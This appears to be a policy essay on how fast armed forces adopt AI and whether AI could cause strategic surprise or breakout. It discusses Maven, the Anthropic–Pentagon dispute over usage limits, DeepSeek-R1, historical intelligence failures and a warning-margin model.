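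Peacetime programmes can miss their targets even with strong support from senior leaders. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, mostly Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The programme had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' money and existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft.

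An armed force can also adopt a technology thoroughly without benefiting. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that an Apache could handle, and the helicopter crews were too busy to use it properly. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. Yet the army kept the programme until 2025, and in 2021 it named a squadron that used the pairing its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Measuring adoption by units equipped or hours flown would have made the programme look successful.

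The barriers vary a lot between countries and between programmes. Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. In the United States, the small firm SpektreWorks won a contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat within a year, under a contract worth only $30 million. Steckler's eight classes are therefore a better guide to where delays arise than to how long they last.

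### What Maven's numbers measure

The strongest evidence of speed comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video. It has since grown into a targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the platform combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on one map. The Middle East command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw boxes around possible targets. A user checks one, compares the aircraft and weapons that could hit it by distance, fuel and time, and orders the strike from the same screen. Before Maven, staff moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

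According to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies Maven's computer vision, computer vision raised the number of targets that staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, raised it to 5,000, according to an anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, but nobody seems to have published the data behind that increase. Users can ask Claude questions in plain English, and it can look for patterns across thousands of detections.

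These figures measure how many targets the staff can process, which is well above how many US forces actually hit. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran:

13,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 342 a day

That is about 7 per cent of the 5,000 a day claimed for Maven with Claude, and a third of the 1,000 a day claimed for computer vision alone. Something other than processing speed must have limited the pace of strikes, perhaps aircraft, munitions, permission to strike or a shortage of targets worth hitting. If so, the faster processing added little to the number of strikes, though it may have let staff compare more options or choose better ones.

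The first day was much busier, with more than 1,000 targets struck. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Manson is more cautious, saying in the Tech Policy Press interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI". US commanders say, however, that AI has shortened parts of the process that used to take hours or days. Planners usually prepare targets for an opening attack well in advance, so the first day is probably a poor test of how fast a force can find new ones.

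Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 provide better evidence. Using Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq. This saved a great deal of labour, but it did not improve on the earlier performance, and an exercise is easier than a war. A force with plenty of trained staff would gain less from this than one with too few.

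It is harder to say whether Maven produced a military advantage. Iran had no obvious equivalent and could not stop the strikes, but the United States would have had far more air power even without AI. Steckler argues that the faster bombing neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights. That is a demanding test, since a capability can work well in a campaign that fails for other reasons. Still, there is little public evidence that the AI changed any outcome of the war.

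Maven is also an example of slow adoption. Nine years passed between the start of the project and March 2026, when the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered that it become a permanent programme with its own budget line. Adding Claude took much less time. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks, and US forces were reportedly using it in the war with Iran about 15 months later. Data had already been connected and users trained, so a new civilian model could improve the system fairly quickly. A rival that timed only this upgrade would underestimate how long it takes to start from nothing. It would also expect the next upgrade too late if it based its estimate on the whole project.

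### GenAI.mil and the 30-day target

The Pentagon introduced AI for office work even faster, through GenAI.mil, an internal website where its staff can use commercial models. In CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), Joshua Marcuse reports that the site opened 54 days after the launch order and had 1.7 million active users roughly six months later. Marcuse is director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, one of the suppliers, so he has an interest in presenting the launch as a success. But even half that many users would be remarkable for such a large bureaucracy.

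The same essay suggests that many people use the site only lightly. Users had processed more than 11 million documents, about six or seven each, or roughly one a month. They had also built 100,000 custom agents, about one for every 17 users. Conversations without documents presumably don't appear in these totals, and "active" could mean anything from daily use to a single login. None of the figures shows whether users' work improved, let alone whether the armed forces became better at fighting.

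The Pentagon wants new models to arrive quickly too. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth set several deadlines:

- Suppliers and the Pentagon's AI office should arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release.
- Seven leading projects, including drone swarms and AI agents for battle planning, should give first demonstrations to users within six months.
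- Every command and service should appoint someone within 30 days to develop AI and new ways of fighting together.
- Contracts for AI services should allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

The 30-day target covers delivery of the model. Hegseth set no deadline for units to change their training or doctrine, although the strategy acknowledges that an AI-first force "requires more than integrating AI into existing workflows". In the same strategy, he gave the services 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data, which a memorandum had already required in May 2021.

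Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the Pentagon and the public on the same day, 19 May 2026. By contrast, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 31 August that the Pentagon had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing. As with Maven, these cases suggest that updating a model from an approved supplier can be immediate, while approving a new product takes months.

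Hegseth cannot remove some of the delays. The strategy creates a board to clear obstacles, but the board can waive only non-statutory requirements. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) points out that programme managers must also follow binding provisions in the 2026 defence authorisation act.

The strategy may also encourage the wrong kind of adoption. Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each AI system and on its "mission impact", which is much harder to measure in peacetime than usage. He also ordered a funding review of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. A commander could protect a budget by using AI where it does not help, much as units once earned credit for flying Shadows.

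### When the supplier says no

A company that supplies a closed model can prohibit some military uses in its contract. It can also train the model to decline certain requests, so the model may refuse a use that the contract allows. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over such limits in early 2026.

In a July 2025 contract with Anthropic, the Pentagon accepted terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When they renegotiated, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop those limits and permit any lawful use, in line with the January strategy. Anthropic refused. On 27 February the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which requires other Pentagon suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in their work for the Pentagon. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic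 challenged the label in court, with mixed early results.

*Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) notes that US forces reportedly used Claude in the opening attack on Iran less than 24 hours after the Pentagon applied the label. The dispute did not immediately cut off the armed forces' access to the model, but it showed how dependent on it they had become. Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks, and Maven had relied on Claude for its language features. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work.

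The Pentagon then found other suppliers. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to provide models on classified networks, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced criticism and resignations from staff. One company's refusal therefore seems to cause delay and expense but not to block access for long, at least for a rich customer with several frontier companies to choose from. A smaller country that relied on a single foreign supplier would be much more vulnerable to a refusal. Limits would also be much harder to get around if all the leading companies insisted on the same ones.

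The Pentagon also wanted looser limits inside the models. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document that asked for a model version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording in a draft and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Even if the wording appeared only in a draft, the Pentagon evidently regarded refusals as an obstacle.

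### Open-weight models in the Chinese military

Militaries can use open-weight models without the developer's consent. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them.

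Chinese procurement records suggest that the army has since turned to Chinese models. In 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, and found references to DeepSeek in a dozen tenders issued by army bodies that year and to Alibaba's Qwen in one. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a combat-support vehicle running on DeepSeek in February 2025, only weeks after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model.

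The records are much weaker evidence of adoption. A tender shows what a unit wants to buy, but the unit may never receive it or may leave it unused. Reuters could not establish whether manufacturers had built all the products. The Chinese army also hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders can't compare its claims with results in combat, as they can to some extent for Ukraine and the United States. China may be adopting AI faster than the United States, but these records are not enough to tell.

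### Is military AI a normal technology?

The dispute over speed is partly about what kind of technology AI is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They say its capabilities may improve quickly, but its effects on society will arrive gradually because organisations are cautious, regulation slows adoption and fitting new tools into existing work is expensive. Steckler's barriers look like a military version of this argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that military AI has its own dynamics and needs separate analysis.

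Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues that military AI is "abnormal". Armed forces compete with enemies, so they have strong reasons to adopt a tool before they fully understand it. Secrecy hides failures that courts, customers or journalists would expose in civilian life. Above all, armed forces often do not bear the consequences of their own mistakes. A hospital that uses a faulty AI tool may be sued, but taxpayers bear the cost of a failed weapons programme, and civilians near a target may die when a targeting system errs.

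Sullivan's main example is Israel's use of AI in Gaza, where AI tools helped the military go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day. The laws of war require commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain for each strike separately, so more targets can mean many more civilian deaths even if every target is lawful. Nobody outside the military can check how accurate the tools were.

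A similar problem arose in Iran, where a US strike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers. In November 2026 Newsweek described press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

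Sullivan makes a good case that armed forces will deploy some AI sooner than a cautious company would, but that case gives less reason to think they will use it well. A force can easily be quick to deploy systems and slow to learn from their errors. If nobody outside can see the errors and few people inside have reason to report them, the force may keep a bad system for years, as the US Army did with the Shadow.

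Armed forces also suffer the consequences of some errors themselves, and in those cases they behave more like cautious hospitals. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship's captain postponed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. The captain and crew would have been the first to suffer if it had failed. Cheap drones need less caution. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a new system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". Who suffers the consequences of a mistake, and how serious they are, probably explains more about the speed of adoption than whether the user is a soldier or a civilian.

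### What armed forces adopt quickly and slowly

Sweeney recommends starting with tasks that are simple but take a lot of time or attention. In one example, four fighters are guarding an important aircraft when their refuelling plane moves unexpectedly. At least two fighters must stay on guard while the others refuel, so someone has to work out when each pair should leave. The rules are clear and software can apply them quickly, but a busy pilot may resort to a rough guess. Sweeney also advises against trying a new fuel-planning tool for the first time on an ocean crossing.

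Sweeney also cites four military officers who concluded in 2021 that people outperform machines once a task becomes complex enough. AI has improved a lot since then, so that threshold has moved. But the advice about where to start still fits how armed forces have adopted AI. They quickly adopt software that runs on systems they already have, helps with work their staff already do and leaves a person to check the result. Software for drafting documents, analysing intelligence and processing targets fits this description. A force that already has the computers, data connections and trained users can probably add a new civilian model within weeks or months, but a force without them may need years.

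Cyber attack may also be one of the fast cases, because a small, specialised unit can use a new model without retraining an army or building a factory, though secrecy makes this hard to check.

Militaries are slow to adopt a capability that needs mass production, new kinds of unit or cooperation between many commanders, or that could kill its users if it failed. Large fleets of autonomous drones have most of these problems. Even Ukraine, under the pressure of war, trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still flew better than the available software. War speeds up the adoption of cheap weapons that soldiers can test and discard, but it has much less effect on the adoption of complex ones.

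## Strategic surprise and breakout

The fourth premise is that a state can fail to notice a new military capability in time to respond, and that the capability then gives a rival a decisive advantage. There are many historical examples of the first claim and far fewer of the second.

### What counts as a strategic technological surprise

A strategic technological surprise, as defined earlier, invalidates core planning assumptions and forces a major response. That definition comes from Langan Riekhof and Lin's *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (2026), which also requires the development to alter a strategic domain. Their criteria come from past surprises of all kinds:

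- who causes the surprise, since a rival's new capability can matter even if one's own country had it first
- who is surprised, which must include someone responsible for overall policy
- how deeply the event disrupts at least one domain
- whether it warrants a major response

Langan Riekhof and Lin relax the first criterion when the surprise is technological, because an invention can upset plans without anyone intending it to. The last criterion is hard to apply in advance because it depends on how strongly policymakers decide to react. Langan Riekhof and Lin accept that this makes the label "somewhat discretionary". A government could make a minor advance strategic by overreacting to it. Whether an advance breaks a planning assumption is probably the more useful test, because planners can write their assumptions down beforehand.

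A surprise attack differs from a technological surprise, which can occur without an attack. The political scientist Richard Betts defines a surprise attack by the victim's failure to appreciate whether, when, where or how the enemy will strike. An attacker can achieve this kind of surprise with old technology, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did with box-cutters.

A new capability doesn't always cause strategic surprise. An AI model that beats its predecessor by the usual margin is new, but planners expect it. Surprise can also come from how an adversary uses a capability it is known to have. In 1962 the United States already knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles, but was surprised that it risked putting them in Cuba.

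Langan Riekhof and Lin also divide surprises by the stage of a technology's life at which they arise. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

| Stage | Their example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Cold fusion, if it had worked | A model does something experts thought was decades away |
| Timing | The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 | A rival matches a leading model years ahead of forecasts |
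| Application | Consumer quadcopters that scout and drop grenades | An army plans air strikes with an office assistant |
| Diffusion | The rapid spread of smartphones and language models | Dozens of armed groups run the same open-weight model |
| Later effects | The printing press, which eventually upset power structures | Officers lose the skill of checking targets without software |

Some analysts think that the emergence of new technology is now a less likely source of surprise because research is so open, and that the greater risk lies in unplanned uses and long-term effects. This view fits cheap drones better than frontier models, because a company can have a new model for months before it tells anyone.

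The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, uses an older list of four types of technology surprise. One type, the revelation of a rival's secret progress, covers this case. Its example is Britain breaking the German Enigma cipher with the help of a machine it kept secret until the mid-1970s.

### Why warnings fail

Most research on warning concerns military attacks, but the same failures recur with technology. The classic study is *Pearl Harbor*, by the historian Wohlstetter. In 1941 several US agencies each held some evidence of Japan's plans. These "signals" were mixed with "noise", or irrelevant and contradictory evidence, such as indications that Japan would attack Siberia instead. Secrecy rules and bureaucracy also kept the agencies from combining their evidence. The book's foreword warns of a "poverty of expectations", in which officials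 watch for familiar dangers rather than likely ones.

Arnold's *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* summarises several sources of noise identified by the intelligence scholar Michael Handel. The enemy may deceive, or may not yet have decided what to do. Japan's general staff resisted the Pearl Harbor plan until October 1941, so American intelligence had no firm decision to discover before then. Other crises can distract a government, and its own assumptions can mislead it. In 1973 Israeli and American analysts reasoned that Egypt and Syria could not win back territory by force and so would not attack. But Egypt's president mainly wanted to shake belief in Israel's invincibility, which did not require winning.

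Collecting more evidence would not fix all of this because, as Betts writes, "without response, warning is useless." In a separate work, *Surprise Attack*, he argues that intelligence services usually do warn political leaders, and that surprise attacks succeed because the leaders disbelieve them.

Handel also described a risk paradox. The more reckless an operation looks, the less the victim expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, applies this to the Hamas attack of 2023. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the plan at least a year earlier, and an analyst reported that Hamas was training for parts of it. Officers dismissed the plan as unrealistic because they assumed Hamas would have to fight its way through an alert army. Wirtz adds that weak actors are especially drawn to surprise, since they can't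 win any other way. A strong state could therefore underestimate a small one that plans to use a good open-weight model in a way that looks reckless.

A government may also wrongly assume that its silence keeps a rival ignorant. During the Second World War, Germany tested metal strips that aircraft could drop to confuse radar, then stopped the work for fear that Britain would learn of it. Britain had the same idea and used it over Germany. Handel concluded that it is safer to assume the enemy knows as much as oneself. Recent progress in AI supports this advice, since OpenAI nearly matched the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview within weeks.

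### The Soviet bomb, 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The first American clue came from a weather plane that flew from Japan to Alaska on 3 September, according to the National Security Archive.

Accounts differ on how far the Soviet atomic test preceded intelligence estimates. Langan Riekhof and Lin put the gap at five years or more, while the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* puts it at nearly three. The July 1948 memorandum to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The test came about ten months before the first date and nearly four years before the second. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later denied that the agency had been surprised, citing an error of only a "few months", but he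 was relying on the date his own memorandum had called remotely possible.

US estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became less accurate as analysts worked on them. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how a 1946 forecast of "between 1950 and 1953" moved towards 1953. The analysts assumed that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviets back, and relied on pre-war geological surveys. They also expected the Soviet programme to follow the American timetable, although the Soviets had stolen American secrets and knew for certain that a bomb would work.

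The CIA had strong evidence that the Soviet Union was not short of uranium. From December 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. Factories can use such calcium to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Only a nuclear use could explain that quantity, which was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Wartime aerial photographs supported the source's figures. But analysts decided that Soviet uranium reserves were too small for a programme of that size, when they should have questioned their estimate of the reserves.

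The test clearly meets the definition of a strategic technological surprise. It ended the assumption of an American monopoly and helped push the United States towards the hydrogen bomb. Arnold notes that Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Truman's security adviser Sidney Souers at first refused to believe the evidence, and that Souers hoped a reactor had exploded. However, the test did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, because the United States already had well over 100 bombs.

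### Sputnik, 1957

Langan Riekhof and Lin also list Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as a strategic surprise. The Soviet Union launched it on 4 October 1957, and the American public panicked. Yet Ryan and Keeley write in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that President Dwight Eisenhower knew it was coming. Their article appeared in the CIA's journal, and the agency has a reason to defend itself, but they support the claim with dated documents. US intelligence estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could launch a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do it that year.

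Eisenhower had also heard that coming second would damage American prestige. One adviser, Nelson Rockefeller, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower nevertheless chose a new civilian-style rocket, Vanguard, over an army rocket that could have been ready a year sooner. He wanted to get better science, protect military secrets and avoid delaying work on missiles. He also kept most of the intelligence secret, so the press and all but a few members of Congress had no reason to expect a launch.

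Sputnik barely qualifies as a strategic surprise by Langan Riekhof and Lin's own criteria, because the person in charge of policy was not surprised by the satellite but misjudged the reaction to it. That reaction had large effects, including the creation in 1958 of the research agency now called DARPA.

The case also shows the difference between strategic warning, that an event is likely within some period, and tactical warning, which gives a date. The CIA provided strategic warning but not tactical warning. It had judged that the Soviets could launch in 1957 but had not predicted that they would. A government that follows a rival's AI laboratories may well be in the same position, fairly sure of what the rival could do but unsure what it intends.

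### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Investors had assumed that leading models needed enormous numbers of the best chips. Many officials had assumed that American export controls on those chips would stop China from producing competitive AI at scale.

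As with uranium, observers mistakenly thought that a scarce input set a firm limit, but engineers found ways to manage with a poorer supply. DeepSeek tailored its software closely to the chips it had, a long-known technique that had become less common while computing power was quickly getting cheaper.

Langan Riekhof and Lin say that R1 shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers, who could follow Chinese progress through papers and patents. But The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* reports that many leading American developers said they were also surprised, and Froman (2025) writes in *DeepSeek* that DeepSeek "stunned many researchers and investors". Specialists who followed Chinese AI probably expected a strong model, while researchers who did not may have been surprised by both its quality and its low reported cost.

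There was plenty of public evidence of DeepSeek's progress before it released R1. Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023, SemiAnalysis had written about it several times, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by autumn 2024. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 that November. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior US officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. R1 appeared a little over four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. If OpenAI's estimate referred to models of that kind, it was roughly right, and officials who heard it had reason to expect a competitor to match o1-preview soon.

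The first political response to DeepSeek included doubt, as in 1949. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says", according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). The government could not answer that question quickly. The technology policy researcher Tim Fist testified to Congress that the initial American reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's own account of its model.

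R1 overturned a planning assumption, so it meets the most important part of the definition of strategic surprise. However, the response seems modest compared with the responses to the Soviet atomic test in 1949 and Sputnik in 1957, and R1 was a commercial product, not a weapon. It is good evidence that governments can misjudge a civilian AI programme, but almost no evidence that such a programme can produce a decisive military advantage.

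### Surprise or a failure to listen

All three events can still count as surprises, even though experts foresaw some part of each. Arnold finds that somebody has usually anticipated the broad outline of a strategic upheaval, and that surprise can come from a failure of warning, of response or of both. A definition limited to events that no expert foresaw would exclude almost every case.

More intelligence collection would have done little to prevent these failures, which occurred at different points. In 1949 the evidence reached government analysts, who misread it. In 1957 an accurate forecast reached the president, who thought the event was unimportant. In 2025 much of the knowledge was outside government, and Langan Riekhof and Lin blame a lack of regular contact between officials and researchers.

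It is also easier to diagnose a "failure to listen" in hindsight. For every expert who correctly predicts a breakthrough, others predict ones that never arrive, and officials have to choose between them without knowing the outcome. The fourth premise depends only on whether a state responds in time, so a warning that leaders ignore leaves the state as exposed as no warning.

### Breakout in nuclear arms control

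Breakout is a stricter concept than surprise because it requires one side to gain an advantage before others can respond. In nuclear arms control, it usually means that a state with a permitted nuclear programme quickly makes enough material for a bomb. Cold War negotiators also used the word for a sudden move beyond a treaty's limits, such as loading stored warheads onto missiles.

Breakout time is something analysts can calculate. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Producing that much from natural uranium takes around 5,000 units of enrichment work. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of a type that did perhaps 0.9 units each a year:

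5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 years

The deal also capped Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium, because a larger stock would have shortened Iran's breakout time. The negotiators aimed for a breakout time of at least a year, after which Iran would still have had to build and deliver a bomb.

The comparison between AI and nuclear breakout fails in several ways. Chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material as something to count, but the computation needed for a given level of ability falls several-fold every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb barely changes.

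There is also no agreed AI counterpart to the 25-kilogram threshold. Benchmark scores would be a poor one, since models with equal scores can differ greatly in military usefulness.

Finally, AI is in constant civilian use. A company that trains a larger model to find software flaws may be doing so to sell a security product, whereas enriching uranium to bomb grade is an alarming sign because it has very few civilian purposes. No treaty forbids training such a model, so a state can do it without visibly breaking any rules.

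The analogy with nuclear breakout partly holds. A state with enough uranium for a bomb still has to build it, just as a state with access to an AI model still has to turn it into a military capability, so in both cases it is useful to ask how long the remaining steps would take.

### The warning margin

That question leads to a simple formula for the warning margin, W:

W = D − R

D is the time from the first observable sign to a usable military capability. R is the time a state needs to notice the sign, decide what to do and carry out a response. The difference, W = D − R, is positive when the state can be ready before its rival; when it is negative, its size is how long the rival has the capability before the state is ready.

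Defence planners already think in similar terms. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, notes that Australia long assumed it would have ten years' warning of a major attack, but its National Defence Strategy now says it no longer does.

For the 1949 test, D was long, because the calcium reports began 32 months beforehand. The warning failed because analysts did not understand the reports until after the test, which made R longer than D however quickly the government then acted. For Sputnik, D was about 26 months, counting from the Soviet Union's 1955 announcement that it planned to launch a satellite. Eisenhower later said that combining the scientific and military programmes could have put an American satellite in orbit first, so W could have been positive, but he chose not to race.

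A very small D may be useless even when someone notices the sign at once. US forces in the Philippines learned of Pearl Harbor nine hours before Japan attacked their airfields, but the attackers still found American aircraft lined up wingtip to wingtip.

D also depends on which sign it is measured from. A research paper may appear years before a weapon, but few papers lead to weapons. An order for 50,000 warheads is much clearer evidence but comes much later. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this choice for an analyst who can alert a leader now or wait for better evidence. An early alert gains time but is more likely to be false, and leaders who have heard several false alarms may ignore the next alert.

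### A software capability and a drone force

Two made-up cases show how the formula works. Their figures are illustrative, based loosely on the lags and adoption times already described.

In the software case, the first sign is a company's demonstration of a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used programs. A rival state gets an equivalent model five months later, and a small cyber unit needs one more month to use it, so D is six months. The defending state must find and repair the flaws in its important systems.

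In the drone case, the first sign is a rival's successful test of a cheap self-guiding drone. The rival then needs a year to turn it into a reliable weapon and two more to build tens of thousands and train units to use them, so D is 36 months. The defender must buy and deploy interceptors, guns and sensors.

| Case (months) | D | Notice | Decide | Respond | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, unprepared defender | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 | −6 |
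| Software, prepared defender | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Drones, fast buyer | 36 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 30 | +6 |
| Drones, slow buyer | 36 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 54 | −18 |

The slow buyer has six times as much warning as the prepared software defender, but its response still comes much later. Such a buyer is quite realistic, given how far the Pentagon's Replicator programme fell short. A long D therefore does not guarantee safety, and a state may find it easier to shorten its own R than to lengthen a rival's D.

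A single value of W can also give false comfort. Suppose that D in the software case is equally likely to be anything from two to ten months. Its average is still six, so the prepared defender has an average margin of one month. But the defender is late whenever D is less than five months:

(5 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 37.5 per cent

If the rival is the first to develop the model and does so secretly, the attack itself may be the first observable sign. In that case, D is zero and W equals −R.

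### Is a breakout likely?

The short time competitors need to reproduce a new model and the slow pace of military adoption together make a strong case against breakout. If competitors match a new model within five months and a drone force takes three years to build, they will have had an equivalent model for at least 31 months by the time the force is ready. They can also see the factories and exercises while the force is being built.

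The argument depends on rivals adopting at similar speeds. Suppose that the leader adopts a capability in A₁ months, the follower in A₂, and the reproduction lag is L. The leader then has the capability to itself for:

L + A₂ − A₁

If the follower obtains the models five months after the leader and both sides take 36 months to adopt them, the leader has the capability alone for only five months. If the follower takes 60 months to adopt them, the leader has it alone for 29 months, even though the models are just as easy to obtain. Slow adoption prevents a breakout only if it is slow for everyone, and Ukraine's experience suggests that adoption speeds vary a lot.

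A stronger reply is that slow adoption does little to delay some capabilities, such as cyber attack. If both sides need only a month to adopt a new model, the leader is still the only side with the capability for five months, but that period begins after one month instead of 36. Rivals have little time to react and little to observe. Defenders must also repair many systems with different owners, and an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw.

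The attacker can also choose when to strike. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) analyses when to use a resource that loses its value once an opponent knows of it. It can be sensible to hold it back until the stakes are high. A state with a secret collection of software attacks might therefore leave them unused for years, and its rivals could mistake this restraint for weakness. Axelrod also argues that better observation may increase the potential for deception, presumably because an observer who sees a lot becomes more confident.

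A software attack is much less certain to be decisive. Victims can often restore computers within days or weeks, and the attack reveals some of the flaws it used. Wirtz similarly argues that surprise in general lets an attacker act briefly without opposition, but that once it fades, the stronger side can use its full power. A software attack would probably matter most just before an invasion or a missile strike, when a few days of confusion would help the attacker a great deal. The attacker would still have to prepare the troops or missiles, which might give some warning.

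Secret intelligence is the more plausible route to a lasting advantage from software alone. A state that could read its rival's encrypted messages could keep this secret, and the rival might go on sending them for years. Britain used its Enigma decrypts sparingly during the war so that Germany would not change its ciphers. An AI-assisted code-breaking method could also stay hidden, leaving no observable sign from which to measure D. However, the Enigma decrypts helped the Allies use large armies and navies that they had spent years building.

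## When companies surprise their own governments

In 2026, the US government twice learned of an important advance from American companies that had made it sooner than expected. One was an AI model that could find and exploit software flaws, and the other was the discovery of mathematical weaknesses in widely used encryption. In both cases, officials had early warning largely because the companies chose to give it. Most research on strategic surprise, by contrast, assumes that a foreign enemy causes it.

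### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic probably had this model for at least a month before announcing it. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the delay before public release implies that training ended by early March. The Pentagon was therefore labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk and cutting ties with it at about the time the company finished training the best hacking model then known.

According to Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Anthropic's model developed its hacking ability without any direction from the company's engineers. If so, Anthropic could not have given officials a firm warning until it had tested the model.

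A company official quoted in Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* said Anthropic then briefed senior officials across the government, including at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and at CAISI, which tests AI models. The official said involving the government early had been a priority, but gave no dates. Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, were "casually chatting" about the model once it was public. Some may have learned of it from the news, though their superiors could have known earlier.

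On 7 April Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the partners. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* reports that around 40 organisations had access. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, and Goldstein reports that 99 per cent of them were still unfixed on the day of the announcement.

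The intelligence agencies also wanted the model, to secure their own code and to find weaknesses in networks. By 19 April the NSA was using it, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA's parent department, which had called Anthropic a risk, was still arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security.

Officials also had a reason to be wary of giving many defenders such a model. Spy agencies keep some software flaws secret so they can exploit them, and they can no longer use any flaw that a Glasswing partner repairs. But leaving a flaw unrepaired may also expose American systems. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Defense One to expect a "real equity conversation", meaning a debate over which flaws to repair and which to keep secret.

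The government seems to have held back some AI models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei does not name them, so it is unclear whether Mythos Preview is among them.

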